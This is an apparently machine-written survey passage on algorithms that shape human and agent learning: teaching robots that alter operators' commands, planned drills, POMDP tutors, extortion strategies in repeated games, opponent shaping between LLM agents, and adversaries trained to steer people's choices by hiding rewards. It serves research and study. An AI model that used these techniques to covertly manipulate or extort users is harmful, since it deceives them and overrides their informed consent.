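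The teaching robot began by exaggerating the bias, and the arm's movements often differed from the person's commands. Later, the movements matched the commands more closely, and people followed the diamond better than those who practised alone had at the same point. People who practised alone kept weaving around the path.

The researchers scored each command by its squared distance from the best command for the arm's true physics. People's commands were significantly closer to the best ones with teaching than without (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The researchers report no term for differences between participants, and a test that counted each person once would have 9 degrees of freedom instead of 19. With the same F value, the result would still be significant (p of about 0.006), although a new analysis could also change F.

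The hypothesis was that teaching would help people become skilled faster. A more direct test of this is whether the benefit of teaching changed between the first and second halves of the interaction, and that change was only marginally significant (p = 0.098). The evidence that teaching improved people's control on average is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped them learn faster.

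People's ratings of their own performance didn't differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.689), and neither did their ratings of how well they understood the robot (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues had expected both ratings to be higher with teaching, and suggest that the interactions were too short for people to notice a difference. The survey included only ten people, so it could also have missed a modest difference.

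The blending of commands may be another reason. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Proximal State Nudging* that people who share control with a machine may be unable to tell their own inputs from its corrections. If the robot arm veers off because the robot is exaggerating a bias, the person may think they steered badly. They may also remember the difficult start more clearly than the smoother finish. As Tian and colleagues describe it, the survey covered performance and understanding but not whether people had noticed the robot altering their commands, which matters for whether they could have consented to it.

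### Better commands without better beliefs

The scoring used people's own commands, so the robot's half of the blend didn't directly count towards the improvement, but the robot still affected the motion they were responding to. When a robot exaggerates a lag to the left, a person pushes harder to the right, and correcting the true lag also requires some push to the right. People's commands could therefore move closer to the best ones in reaction to the arm's current motion, with no lasting change in what they believe. Tian and colleagues don't report testing people again with the teaching switched off, which would have distinguished this reaction from a lasting change in belief.

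The fitting method has a related problem, because different people can give the same commands for different reasons. In the earlier example, an operator who believed B was 0.5 gave a command of 7.8. Someone who correctly believes B is 1, but minds effort only about a third as much, gives the same command. If the method assumes everyone minds effort equally, it will infer that this person underestimates the arm's responsiveness. The robot will then make the arm look more responsive than it is, and could replace the person's accurate belief with a false one.

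Tian and colleagues recognise this danger. If a person has a bias that the model of their choices leaves out, such as looking only a short way ahead, the network will attribute the bias to their beliefs. The robot could then influence the person in ways its designers did not intend.

A 2026 dispute over a different device raised the same issue. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) describes a University of Washington system that lets people move a cursor by tensing their forearm muscles. The software that translates muscle signals into movement adapts while the user learns. The team presented its mathematical framework as a way to predict and shape how users behave.

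Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, argued that the experiment could not isolate how the users learned. The team had estimated each user's rule by fitting a straight line relating the cursor task to the muscle signals over successive short periods. When the software changes, people encounter different cursor positions, so the fitted line can change even if the person's rule does not. For example, someone who always responds gently to small errors and sharply to large ones will seem to have changed if the software starts to produce larger errors. Waggoner also proved that a user whose rule changes and a user whose rule stays fixed can produce identical estimates.

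He suggests adding small random changes to the software so that researchers can see how people respond to disturbances that don't depend on their own behaviour. Tian and colleagues did something similar in their simulations, where the robot acted at random while they collected the data. But in the user study, the twelve people who supplied the data practised without any intervention, so the network had to predict how people would respond to exaggerations that none of those twelve had experienced.

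### One model for every learner

The robot in the user study also taught everyone with the same network, which represented the average of those twelve people. An exaggeration suited to the average learner could therefore make a fast learner overshoot the truth. As a next step, Tian and colleagues suggested personalised models, which could start from a general model of human learning and adapt to each new person.

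Research on physical training had already made some progress with personalisation. Trainers have long used robots to exaggerate people's movement errors, a technique called error augmentation. It is slightly different from exaggerating a quirk of the arm, but works on a similar principle. Aghamohammadi, Bittmann and colleagues (2023), in *Error Fields*, fitted it to each person's own mistakes. Participants wore a robotic exoskeleton on one arm and learned to move a cursor on a screen that plotted the angles of their shoulder and elbow instead of the position of their hand. The personalised robot applied this force:

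force = constant × probability of the error × error

The arm therefore pushed harder in response to errors that a person made often than to unusual ones. Another group had standard error augmentation, which doesn't account for the probability of each error, and a control group practised with neither. The researchers excluded one of the 22 participants.

Personalised training reduced error by 264% more than practice alone and by 80% more than standard augmentation, according to the fitted learning curves. It also took about three and a half times as long as standard augmentation to have its effect, so a teacher with only a few minutes might do better with standard augmentation. Aghamohammadi and colleagues measured these differences during training. They personalised the robot's response to each person's errors, not a model of how that person learns.

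Two later works suggest the problem remains open. *The interplay between haptic guidance and personality traits in robotic-assisted motor learning* says that researchers still don't understand how to choose the best training strategy for an individual. Physical guidance seems to help beginners most, while amplifying errors may suit more skilled people. Srivastava and colleagues call the linear-quadratic approach a strong assumption and don't explicitly model the learner. Their system estimates which situations a driver can learn most from, but in their studies with people it based those estimates on recordings of other novices.

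### Whether the skill lasts

If a robot's lag is known, the robot could correct for it, and the operator would have nothing to learn. *APECS* (2025) takes this approach by adjusting a control system to suit its operator. The reason to teach the operator instead is that they will later need to work without the robot's help, so teaching is worthwhile only if the skill lasts.

How much time teaching could save depends on the task. In *Smooth Operator* (2026), people who used their own hand to control a robot hand became faster and more successful within a single block of practice, without anyone teaching them how the system worked. But *APECS* cites evidence that novices on a pilot-training task were still improving after dozens of runs. Tian and colleagues' participants had about three minutes with each robot, which is too short to show whether teaching would help with a skill that takes longer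 to learn.

Srivastava and colleagues tested 60 people in a driving simulator, without assistance, before and after practice. In the racing task, drivers whom the system had nudged towards useful situations improved their lap times about five times as much as drivers who had ordinary shared control. Drivers who practised alone improved their lap times significantly more than the nudged group, but they collided more often during practice and did worse on two other measures of skill. Tian and colleagues also compared their robot with practising alone, so its advantage might have been smaller, or absent, in a test without its help. Srivastava and colleagues tested people straight after practice and left long-term retention to future work.

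Some evidence suggests that what people learn from automated teaching can last. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) reports that guidance helped novices give robots better demonstrations, and that the novices retained the improvement over time and applied it to other skills. However, they were learning how to teach a robot, not how a robot moves.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) comes closer to the question. Its participants learn to predict what a robot will do, and one group studies mistaken predictions along with their corrections. Participants take one test immediately and another 24 to 36 hours later. According to the paper, other studies of robots teaching people their policies have not included a delayed test. It includes one because, in education research, the benefits of studying errors usually appear in what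 people remember rather than in their immediate performance. An exaggerated lag is also a kind of erroneous example, so a test during the lesson could underestimate its value as easily as overestimate it.

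## Choosing practice to teach people a motor skill

Tian and colleagues' robot arm shared control with people and taught them by altering the movements they saw. A teaching system can also leave the learner in full control and choose only what they practise. The goal is for the learner to perform well alone, so the designers have to measure what the learner can do after the system stops helping.

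### Turning expert demonstrations into drills

At the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, researchers presented an algorithm that plans practice for motor tasks. It divides a task into skills short enough to teach separately, combines these skills in sequence to create new drills, and chooses drills to suit what each student can already do.

The first step uses skill discovery, a family of reinforcement learning methods that identify skills without needing a person to list them. A typical method cuts recordings of experts into segments, gives each segment a short code, and trains a network to reproduce the movement from its code. If there are only a few codes, the network does best when similar movements share one, so each code comes to represent a skill. In parking, one code might cover the approach, another the turn into the bay, and a third the final straightening.

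A teacher can compare a student's attempt at each skill with the experts' attempts. A student who approaches well but turns too late gets drills on turning, perhaps combined with the straightening that follows. Drills also allow more repetitions in the same time. If a full attempt takes 20 seconds and the turn takes 4, a student can practice the turn 30 times in ten minutes of full attempts, or 150 times in ten minutes of drilling the turn alone.

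The researchers tested the algorithm with simulated students and with people, on parking a car with a joystick and writing characters from the Balinese alphabet. Students who practised individual skills performed about 40% better than those who practised only full attempts. Choosing drills for each student added up to 25% more. Dividing the task therefore seems to have helped more than tailoring the drills, particularly since 25% was the largest extra gain.

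The method depends on the experts it learns from, so a student who parks well in an unusual way could appear to lack a skill they don't need.

An earlier project, *Can Co-robots Learn to Teach?* (2016), also used expert demonstrations to teach people, but its robot gave guidance during the task. The robot extracted subgoals from the demonstrations and used them to instruct people who were loading a truck with a scaled-down excavator. The layout changed each time, so the robot had to fit its instructions to the current scene. The experiment had 113 participants. Good performance with live guidance may show only that someone can follow instructions.

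### Planning the next example

To choose drills well, a teacher needs to estimate what the learner knows. *Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning* (Rafferty and colleagues, 2016) treats teaching as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which the hidden state is the learner's knowledge. The teacher keeps a probability for each thing the learner might believe, and picks the next activity based on its expected effect on the learner's beliefs and how long it takes.

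The tasks involved concepts rather than movements. In letter arithmetic, learners used sums such as A + B = 3 to work out which number from 0 to 5 each of six letters stood for. In the number game, they had to identify a rule, such as "odd numbers" or "numbers from 64 to 83".

The teacher could show an example, set a quiz question, or ask a question and then reveal the answer. In letter arithmetic, these took an average of 7.0, 6.6 and 12.0 seconds respectively. A quiz question doesn't teach the learner anything, but the teacher can use the reply to find out what the learner believes.

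Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, rebuilt the system and set out its formulas. To compare activities, the planner adds the time an activity takes to an estimate of the time still needed afterwards:

time still needed = chance that the learner is still wrong × 10 × time of the quickest activity

In letter arithmetic, this comes to 66 seconds times the chance of being wrong. Suppose that chance is 50%, and an example would cut it to 25%. Showing the example scores 7 + 16.5 = 23.5 seconds. A quiz question leaves the chance at 50% and scores 6.6 + 33 = 39.6 seconds. The planner therefore shows the example, unless looking further ahead shows that the quiz answer would lead to much better choices later.

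These predictions depend on how the teacher assumes people learn. Rafferty and colleagues compared three models:

- The memoryless learner holds one hypothesis. If a new example contradicts it, they switch to any hypothesis that fits that example, even one that earlier examples had ruled out.
- The learner with memory also holds one hypothesis, but when they switch, the new one must fit recent examples too.
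- The continuous learner gives every hypothesis a probability and rules out those that conflict with the evidence.

A smaller version of letter arithmetic shows how much the choice matters. Suppose A stands for 0, B for 1 and C for 2, and the learner starts with a random guess and never overlooks an example.

| Latest example | Chance that a memoryless learner is right | Chance that a learner with memory is right |
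|---|---|---|
| None yet | 17% | 17% |
| A + B = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| A + C = 2 | 75% | 100% |
| B + C = 3 | 88% | 100% |

A teacher who assumes that learners have a memory will expect to finish after two examples. If the learners are memoryless, one in four will still be wrong.

In simulations and in experiments with people, Rafferty and colleagues found that planning could speed up learning in both tasks compared with simpler teachers. In the first letter arithmetic experiment, a teacher that picked activities at random was much slower because it used the 12-second questions, which the planners never chose. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers added a random teacher that used only examples and quiz questions.

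In the replication, no learner model clearly led to the fastest teaching. Brückner and Nioche paired three planners and three simpler teachers with each kind of simulated learner, and ran every pairing 50 times. In letter arithmetic, the planners did about equally well with the more sophisticated learners, and no better than a teacher that always showed the example expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty most. In the number game, the planners beat the random teachers but again had no clear advantage over the teacher that tried to reduce uncertainty.

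The planner that assumed a continuous learner tended to overestimate what its learner knew and fail to detect its own mistakes. Memoryless learners often failed to learn the concept. Brückner and Nioche did not test people, so their results can't show which model suits human learners. They suggest that the simpler teacher is a strong baseline, and that beating a random teacher is weak evidence for elaborate planning.

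In classrooms, a tutoring system that used a POMDP to choose what kind of help to give young children produced significantly larger learning gains than one with a fixed policy.

### Teaching someone to learn without the teacher

In the three learner models, examples change what the learner believes but not how they draw conclusions. *Teaching to Learn* (Çelikok, Murena and Kaski, 2023) removes that restriction. Its main example is an AI assistant that helps a user choose which variables to include in a statistical model. The user doesn't know about collinearity, where several variables carry nearly the same information and including them all makes the results hard to interpret.

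The assistant could hide the redundant variables. The user would then build a good model today but repeat the old mistake with the next dataset. Or the assistant could explain collinearity, which would slow the current job but help with later ones.

Çelikok and colleagues use this difference to define manipulation as a quantity:

manipulation level = distance between the model the learner builds with the teacher and the model they would build alone from all the data

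Suppose five variables are redundant and a good model needs only one of them, but a user working alone would include all five. If the user includes only one because the assistant hides the other four, the manipulation level is 4. If the assistant instead explains collinearity and the user then picks one from the full set, the level is 0.

The researchers proved that a teacher who never gets the learner to find the best model alone must either manipulate them or accept a worse result. For example, Zhu and colleagues' learner shrinks every estimate towards zero, so their teacher had to show a false point to teach the right slope. A teacher who could persuade the learner to stop shrinking estimates could show the true point.

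To make a planner prefer explanation, Çelikok and colleagues add the learner's future work to its costs:

total cost = u₁ × error on the current dataset + u₂ × error on similar datasets without the teacher

They tested this on simulated users with 10 independent variables and 15 collinear ones. A user lost a point for each independent variable they left out and each surplus collinear one they included. When u₂ was zero, a teacher that never explained anything had the lower cost. But on ten new datasets with no teacher, users who understood collinearity lost an average of 2.18 points, while the others lost 12.34. When the planner gave the two terms equal weight, it explained collinearity early and had a lower total cost than the teacher that never explained anything.

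The simulation assumed that each explanation had a 50% chance of working and that users never forgot it. It therefore shows that the planner will explain when its objective includes later performance, but not that the explanations would work on people.

The definition of manipulation also has a gap, because it assigns a level of 0 to a teacher who convinces someone of a false principle that then leads them to draw the wrong conclusion from the full data alone. Çelikok and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem by saying they can't guarantee protection from a teacher who changes the target to appear non-manipulative.

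### Testing people without help

Help can raise a learner's scores during practice without teaching the skill. A driver whose car corrects every late turn will stay on the track, but may never learn when to turn. The corrections also remove the errors that the driver would have learned from. Practice scores can't show whether the driver has learned, because they measure the driver and the car together.

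The remedy is to test people without assistance before and after practice and compare them with people who spent the same time practising alone. The made-up scores below show how the two measures can lead to different conclusions.

| Type of practice | Alone, before | During practice | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant correction | 40 | 80 | 45 |
| Drills on weak skills | 40 | 50 | 65 |
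| Practice alone | 40 | 55 | 58 |

Learners who were constantly corrected performed best during practice but worst afterwards. They improved by 5 points, but they would have learned more with no help. Without the group that practised alone for comparison, a researcher might conclude that the corrections had taught them something.

Srivastava and colleagues found part of this pattern in their 2026 racing study. People who had practised alone improved their lap times more than either group that had shared control with the car.

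Drills avoid the simplest form of the problem, since the student makes every movement. But a student can become good at a drill without being able to fit the skill into the whole task, so the final test should use the full task, preferably in a setting the student hasn't practised. In the concept-learning experiments, the researchers similarly counted a concept as learned only if the learner passed an assessment with no examples to help them. In the number game, this meant classifying ten numbers correctly.

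Even that test can miss errors. Someone who believes the rule is "10 to 21" when it is "10 to 20" will pass unless 21 comes up. If the test draws five of the 89 numbers outside the range, 21 will come up about 6% of the time.

Researchers who study people working with AI systems have paid little attention to learning of any kind. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined 74 studies in which people made decisions or produced work with an AI system's help. An earlier analysis of the same studies had found that, on average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone.

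The typical study had one session, no practice trials and 30 tasks. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions in which participants learned the correct answers, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over time. Participants in the other 64 studies had little chance to discover when the AI was wrong.

Berger and colleagues compared the results with and without this feedback. They used Hedges' g to measure the difference between the combination and the better partner alone. A g of 1 is roughly one standard deviation, and a negative g means the combination did worse.

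| Conditions | Estimated difference (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The clearest result is that human-AI combinations did worse when the AI explained its answers but people never learned whether those answers were right. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check how reliable the AI is. The evidence that feedback gives combinations an advantage is much weaker, because both intervals for feedback include zero. No study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could also explain the pattern.

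These figures have the same weakness as scores taken during assisted practice, because they measure how well the person and the AI perform together. In three datasets with trial-by-trial records, people learned to agree more often with an AI that outperformed them, provided they had informative signals to learn from. Agreeing more often raises the joint score even if the person gets no better at the task.

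## Game strategies that make giving in the opponent's best response

Most of the agents described so far needed a model of their partner, or thousands of rounds of practice, before they could steer how that partner changed. In some repeated games, a player can steer an opponent with a fixed rule, without modeling them. The rule changes which moves earn the opponent the most, so an opponent who tries to earn more ends up doing what the player wants.

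The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so two selfish players earn 1 point each when they could have earned 3. Over repeated rounds, each player can respond to what the other did last time. A player using tit-for-tat, the best-known rule of this kind, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

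### How extortion works

Tit-for-tat gives both players the same score in the long run. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a family of similar rules that give one player a larger share. The player, or extortioner, chooses a factor χ and follows a rule that enforces this relation over a long game:

extortioner's score − 1 = χ × (opponent's score − 1)

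The 1 is what each player earns when both defect. With a factor of 3, an opponent who earns one more point per round gives the extortioner three more.

The extortioner has to remember only the last round. In Press and Dyson's example with a factor of 3, it cooperates next with probability 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 or 0, depending on how that round went. The table shows where these numbers come from. "Gain" means points above 1, and "imbalance" is the extortioner's gain minus three times the opponent's.

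| Last round | Extortioner's gain | Opponent's gain | Imbalance | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To set its probability of cooperating, the extortioner starts from 1 if it just cooperated or 0 if it just defected, then adds the imbalance divided by 26. Over a long game, the extortioner's rate of cooperation levels off, so these adjustments, and therefore the imbalance, must average zero. The extortioner thus gains exactly three times as much as the opponent, however the opponent plays. Press and Dyson also proved that remembering more than the last round gives the opponent no advantage.

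| How often the opponent cooperates | Extortioner's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

An opponent who always cooperates gets cooperation back in 7 rounds out of 11. They earn over a third less than the 3 points that mutual cooperation would bring, but any other way of playing would earn them even less. The extortioner can't raise the factor indefinitely, because as it rises, the opponent's best score falls towards 1 and the reason to cooperate disappears.

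Press and Dyson also found rules that let a player fix the opponent's score at any value from 1 to 3. For example, a player who cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the same four outcomes holds the opponent to 2 points, whatever the opponent does. By switching slowly between such rules, a player could reward any habit in the opponent's play, such as a pattern in the last 1,000 moves.

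Extortion works best on what Press and Dyson call an "evolutionary" player, who adjusts their strategy to earn more without considering why the other player behaves as they do. Every such player they simulated ended up cooperating fully, though they did not prove that this always happens. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out that these players adapt rather than evolve. Evolution happens in populations, where successful extortioners would increasingly meet each other and gain nothing.

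An opponent who realises that the extortioner could change the rule can instead refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' scores in the hope of a better deal. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing can't work if the extortioner has, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch" and left the rule running.

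### People against extortionate programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested whether people give in. Sixty first-year biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The researchers did not tell them how long the game would last or whether their opponent was a person or a program. The possible payoffs were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and nothing.

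Two of the programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 (strong) and 1.5 (mild). The other two were generous. They also linked the two players' scores, but when scores fell below the mutual cooperation payoff of €0.30, the program lost more than the person did. A person would earn the most against any of the four programs by always cooperating.

| Program | People | Program's payoff per round if the person always cooperates | Program's actual payoff per round |
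|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | €0.373 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | €0.331 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.300 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.300 | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as they must in theory. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones (p = .011). Excluding the €10 show-up fee, people averaged about €0.13 a round against strong extortion and €0.28 against strong generosity.

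Extortion was unprofitable because people cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extortionate programs, compared with 67.7% with the generous ones (p < .001). Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53.0% in the first ten rounds to 76.0% in the last ten. The increase with the extortionate programs, from 30.3% to 39.7%, was not significant. A third of the people facing extortion never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

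This refusal cost people money. Cooperating 10 percentage points less often with the strongly extortionate program lowered a person's own payoff by €0.011 per round and the program's by €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues describe the refusal as costly punishment, and over half of the participants said a concern for equality had affected their decisions. The programs never changed their rules, so the punishment could not get anyone better terms.

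A simple habit of returning what one receives could explain much of the difference. People cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time otherwise. The generous programs cooperated in the first round and always after mutual cooperation, while the extortionate ones defected in the first round and never cooperated after mutual defection. Someone with this habit would therefore cooperate less with an extortioner even without wanting to punish anyone. A lack of time to learn probably doesn't explain the difference, because people had at least as much reason to learn to cooperate with the extortioner. In theory, switching from never to always cooperating earned people about €0.09 more per round against strong extortion and €0.08 more against strong generosity.

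### When extortion pays

Later experiments let people play the extortioner. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), participants tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy was a best reply to the other's. In the other games, cooperation broke down.

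Unequal power can also make extortion profitable. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) gave some players a stronger position than their partners. In one condition, the researchers classed 13 of the 29 stronger players as extortionate based on how they played. These 13 earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the other 16 (p = .012). Their partners earned 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the partners of the other 16. The players chose their own strategies, so the extortioners may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

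An outside reward for beating one's partner can have a similar effect. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), extortionate players earned less over 49 rounds than generous ones until the researchers added a €10 bonus. Their partners often defected in protest, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. Designers choose an artificial agent's reward, and an agent that earns extra for outscoring people could profit from extortion even if both sides earn less in the game itself.

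### Learning to shape an opponent

Press and Dyson derived their rules by algebra, but an agent can also learn to steer opponents. In this approach, called opponent shaping, the agent chooses actions both for their immediate payoff and for their effect on how another player learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first well-known method, LOLA.

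Most learning agents treat the opponent as a fixed part of their surroundings and adjust their own strategy in whatever direction raises their reward. Researchers call such an agent a naive learner. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is a naive learner about to take one learning step, and it calculates how its own strategy will affect that step:

change in θ₁ = δ × ∇₁V₁ + δη × (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

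- θ₁ and θ₂ are the settings of the two agents' strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent has five: its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four outcomes.
- V₁ and V₂ are the total rewards that agents 1 and 2 can expect.
- ∇₁ and ∇₂ give the rate at which a quantity changes when agent 1's or agent 2's settings change.
- δ and η are the sizes of the two agents' learning steps.

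A naive learner's update consists of only the first term. In the second term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's settings change, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's settings affect the direction in which agent 2 learns.

For example, suppose that each unit of extra retaliation against defection lowers agent 1's payoff by 1 point but strengthens agent 2's incentive to learn to cooperate by 2. If each unit of agent 2's cooperation raises agent 1's payoff by 4 points and η is 0.5, the second term is 4 × 2 × 0.5 = 4 points. A naive learner accounts only for the loss of 1 point and retaliates less, while a LOLA agent accounts for both terms, a net gain of 3 points, and retaliates more.

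When two LOLA agents trained together, they usually learned tit-for-tat and cooperated, while pairs of naive learners ended up defecting. The basic method needs direct access to the opponent's settings. In a game where agents cooperate by collecting coins of their own colour, LOLA agents with this access did so about 80% of the time, but only about 60% when they had to estimate the settings from the opponent's behaviour.

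LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removes this limit with M-FOS, which treats a whole course of learning as one long game. In each move of the long game, M-FOS chooses a strategy for the next episode of the prisoner's dilemma, and the opponent learns from that episode before the next move. M-FOS trains to maximise its total reward over 100 such moves, and it doesn't need access to the opponent's learning algorithm.

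Lu and colleagues compared the methods in a game where each player got −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got −3.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
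| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

LOLA took the larger share, but the naive learner still did better than it would have against another naive learner. M-FOS left the naive learner worse off than if it had always defected. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then alternated between an extortion-like strategy and plain defection. The naive learner changed too slowly to keep up. The evidence that M-FOS can exploit LOLA is weaker, because it did so with only one of the two training methods Lu and colleagues tried.

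Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against an opponent that could see its next strategy and always gave the best reply, so M-FOS could not exploit slow learning. M-FOS rediscovered a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion and scored −0.71. If the opponent cooperated throughout, that score would correspond to an extortion factor of about 3.

Shaping can go badly when both agents attempt it. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because each assumes that it can shape the other without adapting in return. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other and lose 100 points each if neither swerves. Lu and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because each kept going straight to teach the other to swerve.

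### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to large language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and chose each move by producing a single word or letter. The naive learner updated after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after every five episodes, so its training rewarded it for the effects of its play on the opponent's learning. It also saw a running count of past outcomes.

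The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were 4, 3, 1 and 0. The team also tried a version that paid the shaper 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses one if they don't. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer. The scores are averages per round in games played after training.

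| Game | Two naive learners (each) | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for cooperation | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner had learned to cooperate with an opponent that almost never cooperated back, even though it would have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting. This goes beyond extortion, where giving in is the best response. With these payoffs, an extortioner could earn at most about 3.67, because the opponent would otherwise do better by defecting. In the last two games, the same method helped both players, since the shaper earned the most when they cooperated.

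A control experiment suggests that the shaper's extra information alone didn't produce these results. When a naive learner in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma received a count of outcomes within each episode, both players still ended up defecting. But Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, in games with two possible moves and no conversation. A larger model might be better at shaping or at resisting it, and models that can talk could negotiate or make threats.

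*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies shaping to a problem with more players. It uses a later method, Advantage Alignment, in a simulated economy where companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change. The economy ended up wealthier than with standard learning agents, including ones with an added incentive to invest sustainably. However, the researchers had to make climate spending 70 times as effective as in the original simulation before companies' interests conflicted with the common good.

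The learners in all of these shaping studies were software, including the language models that gave in. They adjusted their strategies only to raise their own reward, and Press and Dyson showed that such opponents are easy to extort. Many of Hilbe and colleagues' participants gave up money rather than cooperate on unequal terms, so a shaper trained only on naive learners could badly overestimate how far people would give in.

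## Algorithms trained to push people's choices off course

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) wanted to train an algorithm that could steer people and not just simple simulated learners, so they first fitted a neural network to records of people making choices. They then trained a second algorithm, called an adversary, to steer the network towards behaviour they had picked, and tested the adversary on new people.

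### Practising on a stand-in

The adversary for the simplest task trained for up to 900,000 iterations, far too many to run with people. The fitted network took their place, in three steps:

1. People do the task under ordinary conditions, and the network learns to predict each person's next choice.
2. The researchers freeze the network. The adversary practises on it by reinforcement learning, deciding what the simulated person experiences next and earning reward when that person does what the researchers want.
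3. A new person does the task. The network now only follows this person's choices, so that the adversary can tell what state they are in.

The network is recurrent, which means that it carries a short list of numbers forward from trial to trial as a summary of everything so far:

- next summary = g(summary, last choice, last reward, what the person now sees)
- chance of each choice = h(next summary)

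Training finds the g and h that make the recorded choices most probable, much as Tian and colleagues fitted their model of robot-arm operators. The summary is the hidden part of the augmented state, but its numbers have no assigned meaning.

The adversary worked within fixed limits because without them it could have steered people just by paying them for one option and never for the other. The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

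| Task | What the adversary controlled | Limit | People in the training data | New people | Result with new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-option choice | When each option paid | 25 rewards per option | 484 | 157 | Chose the target option 70% of the time |
| Go/no-go | Order of the signals | 10% no-go signals | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 in random order |
| Trust game, for profit | Share repaid | Five possible shares | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more than with random repayments |
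| Trust game, for fairness | Share repaid | Five possible shares | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with random repayments |

All four results were significant (p < .001). In the go/no-go task and the trust game, the random condition also supplied the training data, so it ran before the others. Differences between the groups of workers could therefore explain some of the effect.

### Hiding rewards from the person

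In the choice task, people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares, if any, would pay. People saw the result only for the square they picked, so the adversary could use up the other square's rewards without their noticing.

For example, suppose the adversary wants someone to pick left and has 25 rewards to place on each square. The person picks left 95% of the time on the 50 trials that come just after a run of rewards, and 60% of the time on the other 50. If the adversary puts all the rewards for both squares on the trials where the person picks left 95% of the time, the person finds about 24 of the 25 on the left and only about one of the 25 on the right. Left seems to give a reward 31% of the time it is picked and right 6%, although both hold the same number of rewards.

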